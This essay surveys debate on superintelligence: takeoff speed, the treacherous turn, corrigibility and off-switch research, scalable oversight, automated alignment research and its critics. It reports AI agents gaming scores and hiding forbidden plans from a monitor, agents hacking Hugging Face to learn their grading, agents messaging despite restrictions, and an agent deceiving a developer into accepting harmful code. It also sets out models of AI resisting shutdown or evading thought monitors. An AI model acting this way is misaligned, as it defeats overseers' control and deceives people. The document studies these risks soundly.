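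Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Those who fear AI expect it to work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that killing everyone would be bad. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. A program that considers only moves on the board is no threat, and they see no reason why a program that can think about the world broadly enough to be dangerous could not also question whether winning at Go matters.

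In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. He argued that a superintelligence could consider changing its goal, but would judge any new goal by its present one. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be the one it had. An exception might arise if a stronger AI promised to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser took up conservation, and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found if not. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so led to more paperclips.

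The Go program could also consider whether killing everyone is bad. By its own standard, it is bad only if it makes the program lose games. Greater intelligence would not change that judgment, because it would not lead the program to accept a statement it has reason to think false.

Häggström admits that his reply fails if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: objective moral facts exist, every sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and knowing them compels such a mind to act on them. Even then, people might not be safe. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

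Häggström has the stronger argument here. People sometimes revise their goals, but they have many conflicting goals and often do not know what they want, so their example does not show that every intelligent mind would do the same. But his reply assumes a mind with one clear, stable final goal. Bostrom made the same assumption in 2003 and said that his reasoning need not apply to humans, who may have no top goal at all. It may not apply to today's language models either, since nobody writes a final goal into them. A model whose tendencies are only partly consistent might revise them after reflection, and the result could be better or worse than what its makers intended.

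### What changes if takeoff is slow

Benthall thought that without an explosion there would be much less risk of catastrophe. He was right about some parts of Bostrom's argument, but others hardly depend on speed:

| Part of the argument | Takeoff in days | Takeoff over decades |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals differ from those its makers intended | Possible, with almost no time to notice | Just as possible, with more time to correct them |
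| Milder failures give a warning | Few or none | Probably many |
| A dangerous AI hides its goals | Only for days | For years, through many tests |
| One system dominates | Quite likely | Unlikely unless rivals fall behind for other reasons |
| People gradually hand over control | No time for this | Possible |

Domination by one system is the danger that depends most on speed, though acceleration matters as much as the length of the takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two economies that follow the same growth curve, with one a step ahead. If growth is exponential, the leader stays larger by the same factor, but if growth is faster than exponential, that factor increases. With the curve they chose, the leader is 20 times as large as the other economy at one point and about 150 times as large one step later. A small head start could therefore become overwhelming if acceleration lasts long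 enough, while steady exponential growth would let rivals remain competitive. Competition would not necessarily protect people. Several AI systems with bad goals might hold one another in check, or people might be an obstacle to all of them.

The chance to learn from milder failures depends on how much capability rises between releases. Ord warns that self-improvement could make these jumps so large that society never sees the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. Suppose an AI begins to do visible harm when its capability reaches 10 on some scale, and could do irreversible harm at 100. If each release doubles capability, from 8 to 16, 32, 64 and 128, three releases give a warning before one could do irreversible harm. If a company instead improves its AI in private until it is 20 times as capable, the next release takes capability from 8 to 160 with no warning in between. Frequent small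 releases during a fast takeoff would also produce warnings, but they might leave only days to respond.

A slow takeoff also makes the treacherous turn harder. Companies now replace their models every few months, so a model that waits for years would probably be replaced by a successor with different goals. It could act early, when it would probably fail and alert everyone, or it could try to make its successors share its goals.

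### Risks that come from AI building AI

Ord's list of the dangers of self-improvement includes the possibility that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. An AI that wrote the training programs, chose the data and graded the results would have many opportunities to do this. It could happen even if the feedback loop were slow or too weak to sustain itself, as long as people stopped checking the work closely. Retraining the latest model might not solve the problem if the AI that did the retraining had the same hidden goals.

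Ord also expects self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is ten years away and the research needed to control it will take six, so safety comes first by four years. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, safety still comes first, but by less than five months. If it makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research only three times as fast, dangerous AI arrives after one year and the means of controlling it after two. Laws and public debate may not speed up at all. Neither speedup in this example keeps building on itself, so the danger does not require an intelligence explosion.

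Complexity could shut people out of the self-improvement process even if there were plenty of time. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares asking people to guide a far more intelligent AI with asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner before its walk, but it cannot understand the choice to move. If the self-improvement loop runs without further human involvement, the system people start it with is already either aligned or not. Conitzer doubts that anyone can get this right beforehand, because leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the past two years that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated.

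People may also give up control without any system seizing it. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule an AI that had labelled the defendant high-risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats such delegation as a permanent disaster only if people lose both their influence over the future and every realistic way of getting it back. This could happen even if AI were not better than people at everything. A slow takeoff might even make it more likely, since each step would seem sensible and institutions would have time to become dependent on AI.

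Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that extinction is much harder to establish than serious harm or loss of control. People live in many places and under very different conditions, so some might survive even an unprecedented disaster. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to stop the harm, adapt or recover would fail, and misaligned goals alone do not explain that.

### One decisive attempt or many problems at once

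Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book still predicts extinction, but its argument no longer depends on a fast intelligence explosion. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems rather than designing them, so nobody chooses the goals that result. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplies energy, and people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's eventual goals to be at least that far from what its training rewarded. A powerful enough AI, they argue, would use the world's resources for those goals, and people would die as a result. On this view, an AI that human researchers had improved slowly over decades would be just as lethal.

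They still think humanity gets only one real attempt, but because of a threshold rather than speed. Developers can test an AI safely only while it is too weak to take over. The first system that could take over will face a choice that no earlier test could reproduce, much as a space probe meets conditions in flight that engineers cannot fully recreate on the ground. In their illustrative story, as Conitzer describes it, the AI comes to think in something like a different language, so safeguards that look for dangerous thoughts no longer recognise them. A human reader can easily follow the steps by which it takes over.

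A threshold makes the first attempt decisive only if the world is unprepared when AI crosses it. In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to strengthen their defences, other AI systems would be nearly as strong as the leading one, and each model would work in conditions close to those in which developers had tested the previous one. Christiano made much the same argument against a sudden conquest. The argument would fail if all the leading systems shared the same hidden flaw, which is plausible when companies train them in similar ways. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that catastrophe does not require a fast takeoff, but their near-certainty of catastrophe also assumes that years of warnings would not lead to much better methods.

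MacAskill and Moorhouse consider AI takeover a serious danger, but they expect many other dangers at around the same time, so they reject the view that everything depends on whether AI takes over. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI does as much research as people, they expect a century of technological progress within a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would follow the discovery of fission by about 200 days, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier.

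The problems they expect include new biological weapons and swarms of tiny drones. They calculate that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Countries might race to claim resources in space, and people would have to decide whether AI systems can suffer and what rights they should have. A company or government could also use AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but an automated army could be built to obey every order.

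MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends more on speed than Yudkowsky and Soares's does, though it does not require a takeoff in days. Most of the problems they describe might also arise over a century of slower progress, but governments could then deal with them one at a time and learn from their mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also stress that the acceleration would be uneven, because human thought and elections would not speed up along with technology. If technology moved ten times as fast, people would therefore have a tenth of the time for each decision.

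Aligned superintelligence could help with some of these problems, but others may arrive before it. Some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, may be possible only while nobody knows who will hold it. Alignment could also make the problem of dictatorship worse, since an army of AI systems that reliably did what its owner intended would be more useful to a dictator than one that might disobey.

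## The alignment research the idea produced

The first alignment researchers prepared for an AI that would arrive suddenly, rewrite its own program and soon be too powerful to correct. Its goals would have to be right before anyone switched it on and stay right through every rewrite. MIRI in California and Bostrom's institute at Oxford worked on these problems for more than a decade. As more researchers came to expect a gradual takeoff based on ordinary machine learning, they turned to supervising existing systems.

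### Choosing a goal

In his 2014 book, Bostrom called the task of getting human values into a machine the value-loading problem. The obvious approach of writing the goal down is unreliable because every simple definition allows a solution that nobody wanted. An AI told to make people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

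Bostrom saw more promise in value learning, in which programmers give the AI a way to find out what to value. He pictured a sealed envelope containing a description of the values the AI is meant to promote. The AI can't open the envelope, but it can guess at the contents from what it knows about the people who wrote them. Daniel Dewey had given a formal version in *Learning What to Value* (2011), in which an agent weights every possible goal by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected value. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that people want a forest cleared, which would be worth 10 units, and 10% sure that they would consider it a disaster worth −200. The expected value of clearing the forest is 9 − 20 = −11, so the AI leaves it alone. Somebody still has to specify what counts as evidence about human values, and a mistake there could be as harmful as a mistake in the goal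 itself.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Corrected for that mistake, his wish is for box B. The AI would make this kind of correction for all of humanity and act only where the corrected wishes largely agreed. That way, the programmers would not impose their own moral opinions on everyone for ever.

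Nobody knows whether people's corrected wishes would agree, or whether the result would depend on the order in which people learned things. Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete soon after he published it, and he later recommended giving the first powerful AI a limited task instead. The proposal also shows how much the expected takeoff shaped the research. Choosing a goal to govern the whole future is urgent only if one system will soon decide everything, and nobody has to do it in advance if many systems share the world and people can still correct them.

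### Letting people correct it

Because the first goal might be wrong, researchers also wanted an AI that would let its makers change it or switch it off, a property they called corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2015), three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute studied an AI with a single off switch.

Suppose the AI expects 10 units of value from continuing its task. If shutting down is worth nothing to it, it has a reason to disable the switch. If the designers make shutting down worth 15, it has a reason to press the switch itself, or to frighten someone into pressing it. Armstrong suggested automatically adjusting the value of shutdown to equal what the AI expects from continuing, here 10. The AI then has no reason to interfere with the switch, but it also has no reason to preserve it. If it builds a successor, it will leave the switch out if including one would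 reduce the value it expects by even 0.01 units. No design in the paper met all of the paper's requirements.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley tried to solve the problem by describing a robot that is designed to do what its owner wants but is uncertain what that is. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to the owner and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 units on average. Proposing the plan and letting the owner stop it is worth 6, because the owner will block the plan if it is harmful. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, but that reason disappears once it is certain what its owner wants. Ryan Carey pointed out in a 2017 paper for MIRI that a robot with a faulty model of its owner could become certain of the wrong goal, and would then resist correction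 when it needed it most.

### Trusting a successor

A self-improving AI also has to judge whether its next version will be safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty with this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined an AI that acts only if it can prove, in a fixed system of mathematical logic, that the action is safe. The AI is trying to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule.

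1. The AI can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it isn't intelligent enough to predict them. It needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It knows that the successor will act only after finding a proof, in the same logic, that the action is safe.
3. It therefore has to prove that whenever this logic contains a proof that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
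4. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb published a theorem about such proofs. Take any statement S. If a logic strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof in this logic, then S is true", it can also prove S outright.
5. S could be "launching every missile is safe". If the logic could vouch for all its own proofs, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, and its proofs would be worthless.

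The AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker logic, because a stronger logic can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor can approve only a successor with an even weaker logic. An AI whose logic is ten levels above the weakest can have a line of ten successors, each able to prove less than its maker, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is supposed to achieve.

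MIRI's best-known response was *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, which replaced proof with probability. Simple programs bet on mathematical statements as if in a market, and the prices serve as probabilities. The method sets the prices so that no program can win unlimited amounts while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that uses this method comes to trust its own future beliefs without running into Löb's theorem. However, the method is far too slow for practical use.

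Löb's theorem is proven, but it has little direct bearing on current AI, because companies approve a new model after testing it and nobody expects a proof. MIRI defended the work by arguing that if people could not solve a problem even for an idealised machine with unlimited computing power, they did not understand it well enough to solve it for a real one. A looser version of the difficulty also applies to real systems, because anyone who has to approve something more intelligent than themselves can't rely on predicting what it will do.

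### Alignment for ordinary machine learning

Christiano, who expected a gradual takeoff, worked on different problems. In his essay *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), he argued that people might build AGI by scaling up known techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, researchers could study those techniques and run experiments. They could also avoid having to align a superintelligence directly if they could align each system well enough for it to help supervise the next.

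His best-known contribution, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), written with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, presented a practical form of value learning. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated figure and picked the clip they preferred. One network learned to predict their choices, and another learned to move the figure in ways the first predicted they would prefer. About 900 choices were enough to teach the figure to do a backflip, which is very hard to define in a formula. Companies later used the same method to train chatbots. The method rewards whatever people approve of, so it works only as long as they can tell good work from bad.

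Christiano's proposal for harder tasks, iterated amplification, starts with a model that can answer only easy questions. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model, and combines the answers. Together, the person and the copies can do more than either could alone. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, replace the old copies with it, and repeat the process with harder questions. If every round preserves what the person intended, the model can become much more capable than its supervisor without anyone having to judge a superhuman answer in a single step.

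Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested this on five toy problems in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018). In one, the model had to predict where an item would end up after the same shuffle of 64 items was repeated many times. The item's position after 16 shuffles follows from two simpler answers, its position after eight and where another eight would take it from there. The model learned almost as well as one trained on correct answers from the start. But a program, rather than a person, split up the questions, and all five problems divide neatly into parts.

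Many real questions don't divide so neatly, and errors can accumulate when they do. If 1% of the smaller answers are wrong and a question needs 100 of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. Yudkowsky also doubted that many copies of a weak, safe mind would together make a strong one, or that training would preserve the person's intentions exactly.

In a related proposal called debate, two AIs argue for different answers before a human judge. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Amplification and debate are both forms of scalable oversight, methods for weaker judges to supervise more capable systems.

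### MIRI gives up on a technical solution

MIRI also published a research agenda on machine learning in 2016. In 2017 it began new lines of work and kept most of the results private. At the end of 2020 it reported that these had largely failed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down large training runs, and in January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would come before research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the development of more powerful systems. Three months later, Oxford closed Bostrom's institute after years of friction between it and the philosophy faculty.

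MIRI's failure is some evidence that alignment is hard, since talented people had worked on it for two decades. But much of that work concerned idealised agents that had a fixed goal or reasoned in a formal logic. Someone who thinks these were the wrong problems has less reason than MIRI did to conclude from the failure that alignment is hard.

### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a programme called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and by Jan Leike. It aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling a superintelligence within four years, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The plan was to build an AI alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then run it on a huge scale.

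Collin Burns and colleagues on the programme studied how a weak supervisor might train a stronger system in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a superintelligence, so they used a small model in place of the people:

1. They trained a model at about the level of GPT-2, a system from 2019, on the correct answers to a task.
2. That weak model answered new questions and made many mistakes.
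3. They trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on the weak model's answers, including the mistakes.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-4 on the correct answers.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered. For example, the weak model might score 60%, and GPT-4 might score 90% when trained on correct answers. If GPT-4 scores 75% when trained on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered half the gap. It would recover none of the gap if it merely copied the weak model, mistakes included.

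On a set of language tasks, simple training typically recovered about a quarter of the gap when the difference between supervisor and student was largest. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to let GPT-4 keep its own answer when it confidently disagreed with its supervisor, which raised the figure to nearly 80% and brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, simple training recovered only about 10% of the gap and the best method about 20%. This was discouraging because the preference task was the closest of the three types they tried to how companies align chatbots.

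GPT-4 could outperform its supervisor because it had already learned much about the tasks from its general training. It mainly learned from the weak answers what to do with that knowledge. Burns and colleagues warned that this might not carry over to superintelligence. GPT-4 had been trained on many examples of people doing similar tasks, but no text shows anyone doing superhuman work. A superhuman model might also learn to repeat human mistakes because it could easily predict them.

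Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI promised. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued the same line of research.

### Later results on oversight

Other groups have since tested debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about a story they had not read, while two AI debaters that could read it argued for different answers. The judges answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, which made many lies easy to expose. A debate about whether a new training method is safe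 would often have no text to quote.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated how the success rate of oversight would change as the supervised system became more capable than its overseer. When the system was 400 Elo points ahead on a scale of general ability, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debates, but only 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in a program. Success rates fell further as the difference grew.

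By 2026, AI agents were doing research on weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments, built on the results and outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic, nine Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% of the performance gap on a chat dataset, so the student did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. This took 800 hours of agents' work and cost about $18,000.

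The agents had an advantage that supervisors of a superintelligence would lack, so more of the original problem may remain unsolved than a score of 0.97 suggests. The agents could keep trying methods until their score rose, but calculating that score requires the correct answers. People supervising an AI on questions they couldn't answer would have no such score, and would have to hope that a method the agents found elsewhere still worked.

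### Having AI do alignment research

Work on Superalignment's plan for automated researchers continued after the team disbanded. The plan uses self-improvement, the process that alarmed Yudkowsky, to make AI safer. If AI can speed up AI research, it might speed up alignment research too.

The most thorough test so far is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour for which tests already existed, including agreeing with a user's false belief, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and answering confidently without knowing the answer. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and submitted it for scoring.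 The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on only one test. Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the scoring program calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, and the overall score was the geometric mean of those shares. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on one test and none on another would score zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and it kept one further test hidden from the agents.

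The agents' top-scoring methods improved the hidden-test result for all ten failures. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20%.

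The comparison favored the agents, because the people submitted ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

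In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is close to what the plan would eventually require, which is for a weaker AI to align a stronger one. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet's best method used only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The result does not show that the two versions were almost equally safe in other ways.

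### Judging which research is worth doing

An agent can use tests of this kind to check whether a method worked, but not to decide which problem matters. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model beat experts at designing experiments once someone had supplied the problem. Models did much worse on TASTE, where they had to choose between proposals for safety research.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers had discussed and were highly confident in. The 77% agreement used as the human standard comes from a still narrower selection of comparisons,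 in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

Even on these clearer cases, Claude Fable 5's 60% was the only result statistically distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues found two causes. Swapping the order of the proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave proposals too much credit for closely answering the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies it was right on only about four of the other 18. This kind of bias may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement.

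Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so TASTE cannot reliably rank the models. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a similar weakness in other fields. They gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions much better than the specific approaches. This comparison measures similarity to human research rather than quality, since a good idea might be one that nobody else had.

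### Whether an untrusted AI can align its successor

Critics object that the plan is circular. Developers want AIs to do alignment research because they don't know how to make a powerful AI trustworthy, yet they would have to rely on one AI to align the next. If the first AI had hidden goals, it could behave well until it had passed them on to its successor, a form of the treacherous turn.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail even if no AI had bad intentions. They describe a chain in which people and one generation of AI work together to align the next. If the people and AI find no solution, they at least know they have failed. But they might produce convincing research with a serious error that none of them can see, and then build the next system, wrongly believing it is safe. Alignment research is especially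 prone to this because many of its tasks have no clear measure of success.

Defenders reply that people need not trust the first AI researcher if they can check its work. In a forum post, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that even a potentially untrusted AI can do tasks whose results anyone can easily verify. Automating those tasks would give people more time to decide what to measure and to study how a future AI might cause harm. The first AI researcher would also be only about as capable as a person, so people could understand its work and keep it under guard. Each generation would have to help with a successor only slightly more capable than itself, as in Christiano's amplification.

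The reply works well for the failures that Chen and colleagues studied. Their agents sometimes cheated, but none of the methods the paper reported came from cheating. A monitoring program read the agents' written reasoning and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An AI that was seriously trying to deceive its overseers would be less likely to write down its intentions. It is also unknown how many cheats the monitor missed.

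The reply is weaker where results are hard to check, such as whether a safety method will still work on a much more intelligent model. Leaving such questions to people does not remove the risk, because the TASTE researchers often disagreed about what was worth doing. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much either, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Small risks also add up over successive generations of models, unless someone notices and corrects a mistake before the next system is built on it. If each generation had a 99% chance of aligning the next correctly, ten generations in a row would succeed about 90% of the time. At 95%, they would succeed only about 60% of the time.

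The time available for such corrections depends on the speed of the takeoff. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. They expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and measuring those reliably would take many long runs. Feedback on capability is easier to get, which supports Ord's worry that capability research would speed up more than alignment research. Developers would have to delay the next model until the slower alignment tests had finished.

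## Criticism of superintelligence as a guide to research and policy

Chollet and Thorstad disputed whether AI could improve itself explosively. Other critics care more about how belief in superintelligence has affected research, public debate and policy. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected about 35 objections of both kinds, from "Superintelligence is Impossible" to "Something Else is More Important", along with insults such as "technopanic" and "crypto-religious". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is grave, likened outright denial of it to climate change denial. The comparison makes the evidence for his side look stronger than it is, since climate scientists have measured the warming. He concedes that the evidence about a future superintelligence is weaker, because there is no such system to test yet.

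### Speculation and the wrong problems

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without getting into technical questions. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, likewise points out that robots running amok are a staple of popular entertainment.

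If the theory was only speculation, researchers who built on it may have studied the wrong problems. For example, MIRI's theorems about idealised machines had little relevance to the neural networks that companies later built.

The early writers did better at predicting how an AI might misbehave. In 2008 Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent chess robot would break into other computers to play better chess. OpenAI's agents did something similar during a test in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other agents exchanged messages through an old wiki site despite restrictions on contact. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed another case, from an unusually permissive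 test of hacking skills. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), one of Anthropic's agents invented identities and tried to trick a real software developer into accepting harmful code, though no damage is known to have resulted.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI's agents followed a logical path to an outside server after OpenAI failed to restrict them properly, and that they were not really cheating or hacking. But Omohundro predicted something close to this. His robot breaks into computers without malice, because doing so serves its goal and nothing stops it.

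The incidents support the theory's claim that an AI may take forbidden steps towards a harmless-looking goal, but not its claim that an AI would hide its aims for years and then seize power. The likely cause was that training rewards high scores, and the agents looked for a way to get them. MIRI had studied agents with a final goal written into them, but nobody wrote one into these agents. Better isolation and monitoring would have done more to prevent the break-in than a solution to the Löbian obstacle. The complaint that researchers worked on the wrong problems is therefore fair to much of MIRI's mathematics, but less fair to the work on human feedback and oversight, which Christiano and others took up because of the same worry.

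### Whether the future crowds out the present

Researchers in AI ethics study the harm that existing systems do. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after a face-recognition program wrongly matched him to a picture of the thief.

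When an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored exploited workers, the mass copying of other people's data and the growing power of a few companies. A *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint that year. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its instruction to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

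The complaint assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants in the main groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about AI's threat to humanity's existence, another about its present harms and another about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

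This is how reading about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing:

| Study | Participants | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Capability +0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not measured this way | Likelihood +0.36, impact −0.42 on 10-point scales |
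| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | Capability +0.12 on a 5-point scale; likelihood +0.07, impact +0.11 on 10-point scales |

Of these figures, only the drop of 0.42 fits the distraction hypothesis. It fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study also considered present harms more likely than catastrophes, even after reading about catastrophes.

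This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. But someone answering a survey can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. Reading five headlines once also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions her experiments leave open. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

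Experts disagree about which AI risks are most worrying. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, while 23.5% picked the centralisation of power and 22.1% picked disinformation.

Both sides share some of these worries. Gebru fears the concentration of power, and so do MacAskill and Moorhouse, for partly different reasons. A law that made companies report accidents and let outsiders test their systems would help with both present and future dangers. But a grant for research on aligning superintelligence would not help Robert Williams, and nobody has shown how much of that money would otherwise have gone to people like him.

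### Transhumanist roots and the comparison with religion

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share many members and a hope that technology will transform humanity and carry it into space. Rationalism here means the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

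Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies, which includes transhumanism, back to twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the same wish to perfect or replace humanity now drives the pursuit of AGI, at the expense of people who have little say in it. They also object on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should do in every case. They want developers to build systems with defined tasks instead.

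The history partly supports the critics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed their ideas among the Extropians, and in 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996. But Turing had voiced the worry about machines taking control in 1951, and Good in 1959, both independently of any transhumanist movement.

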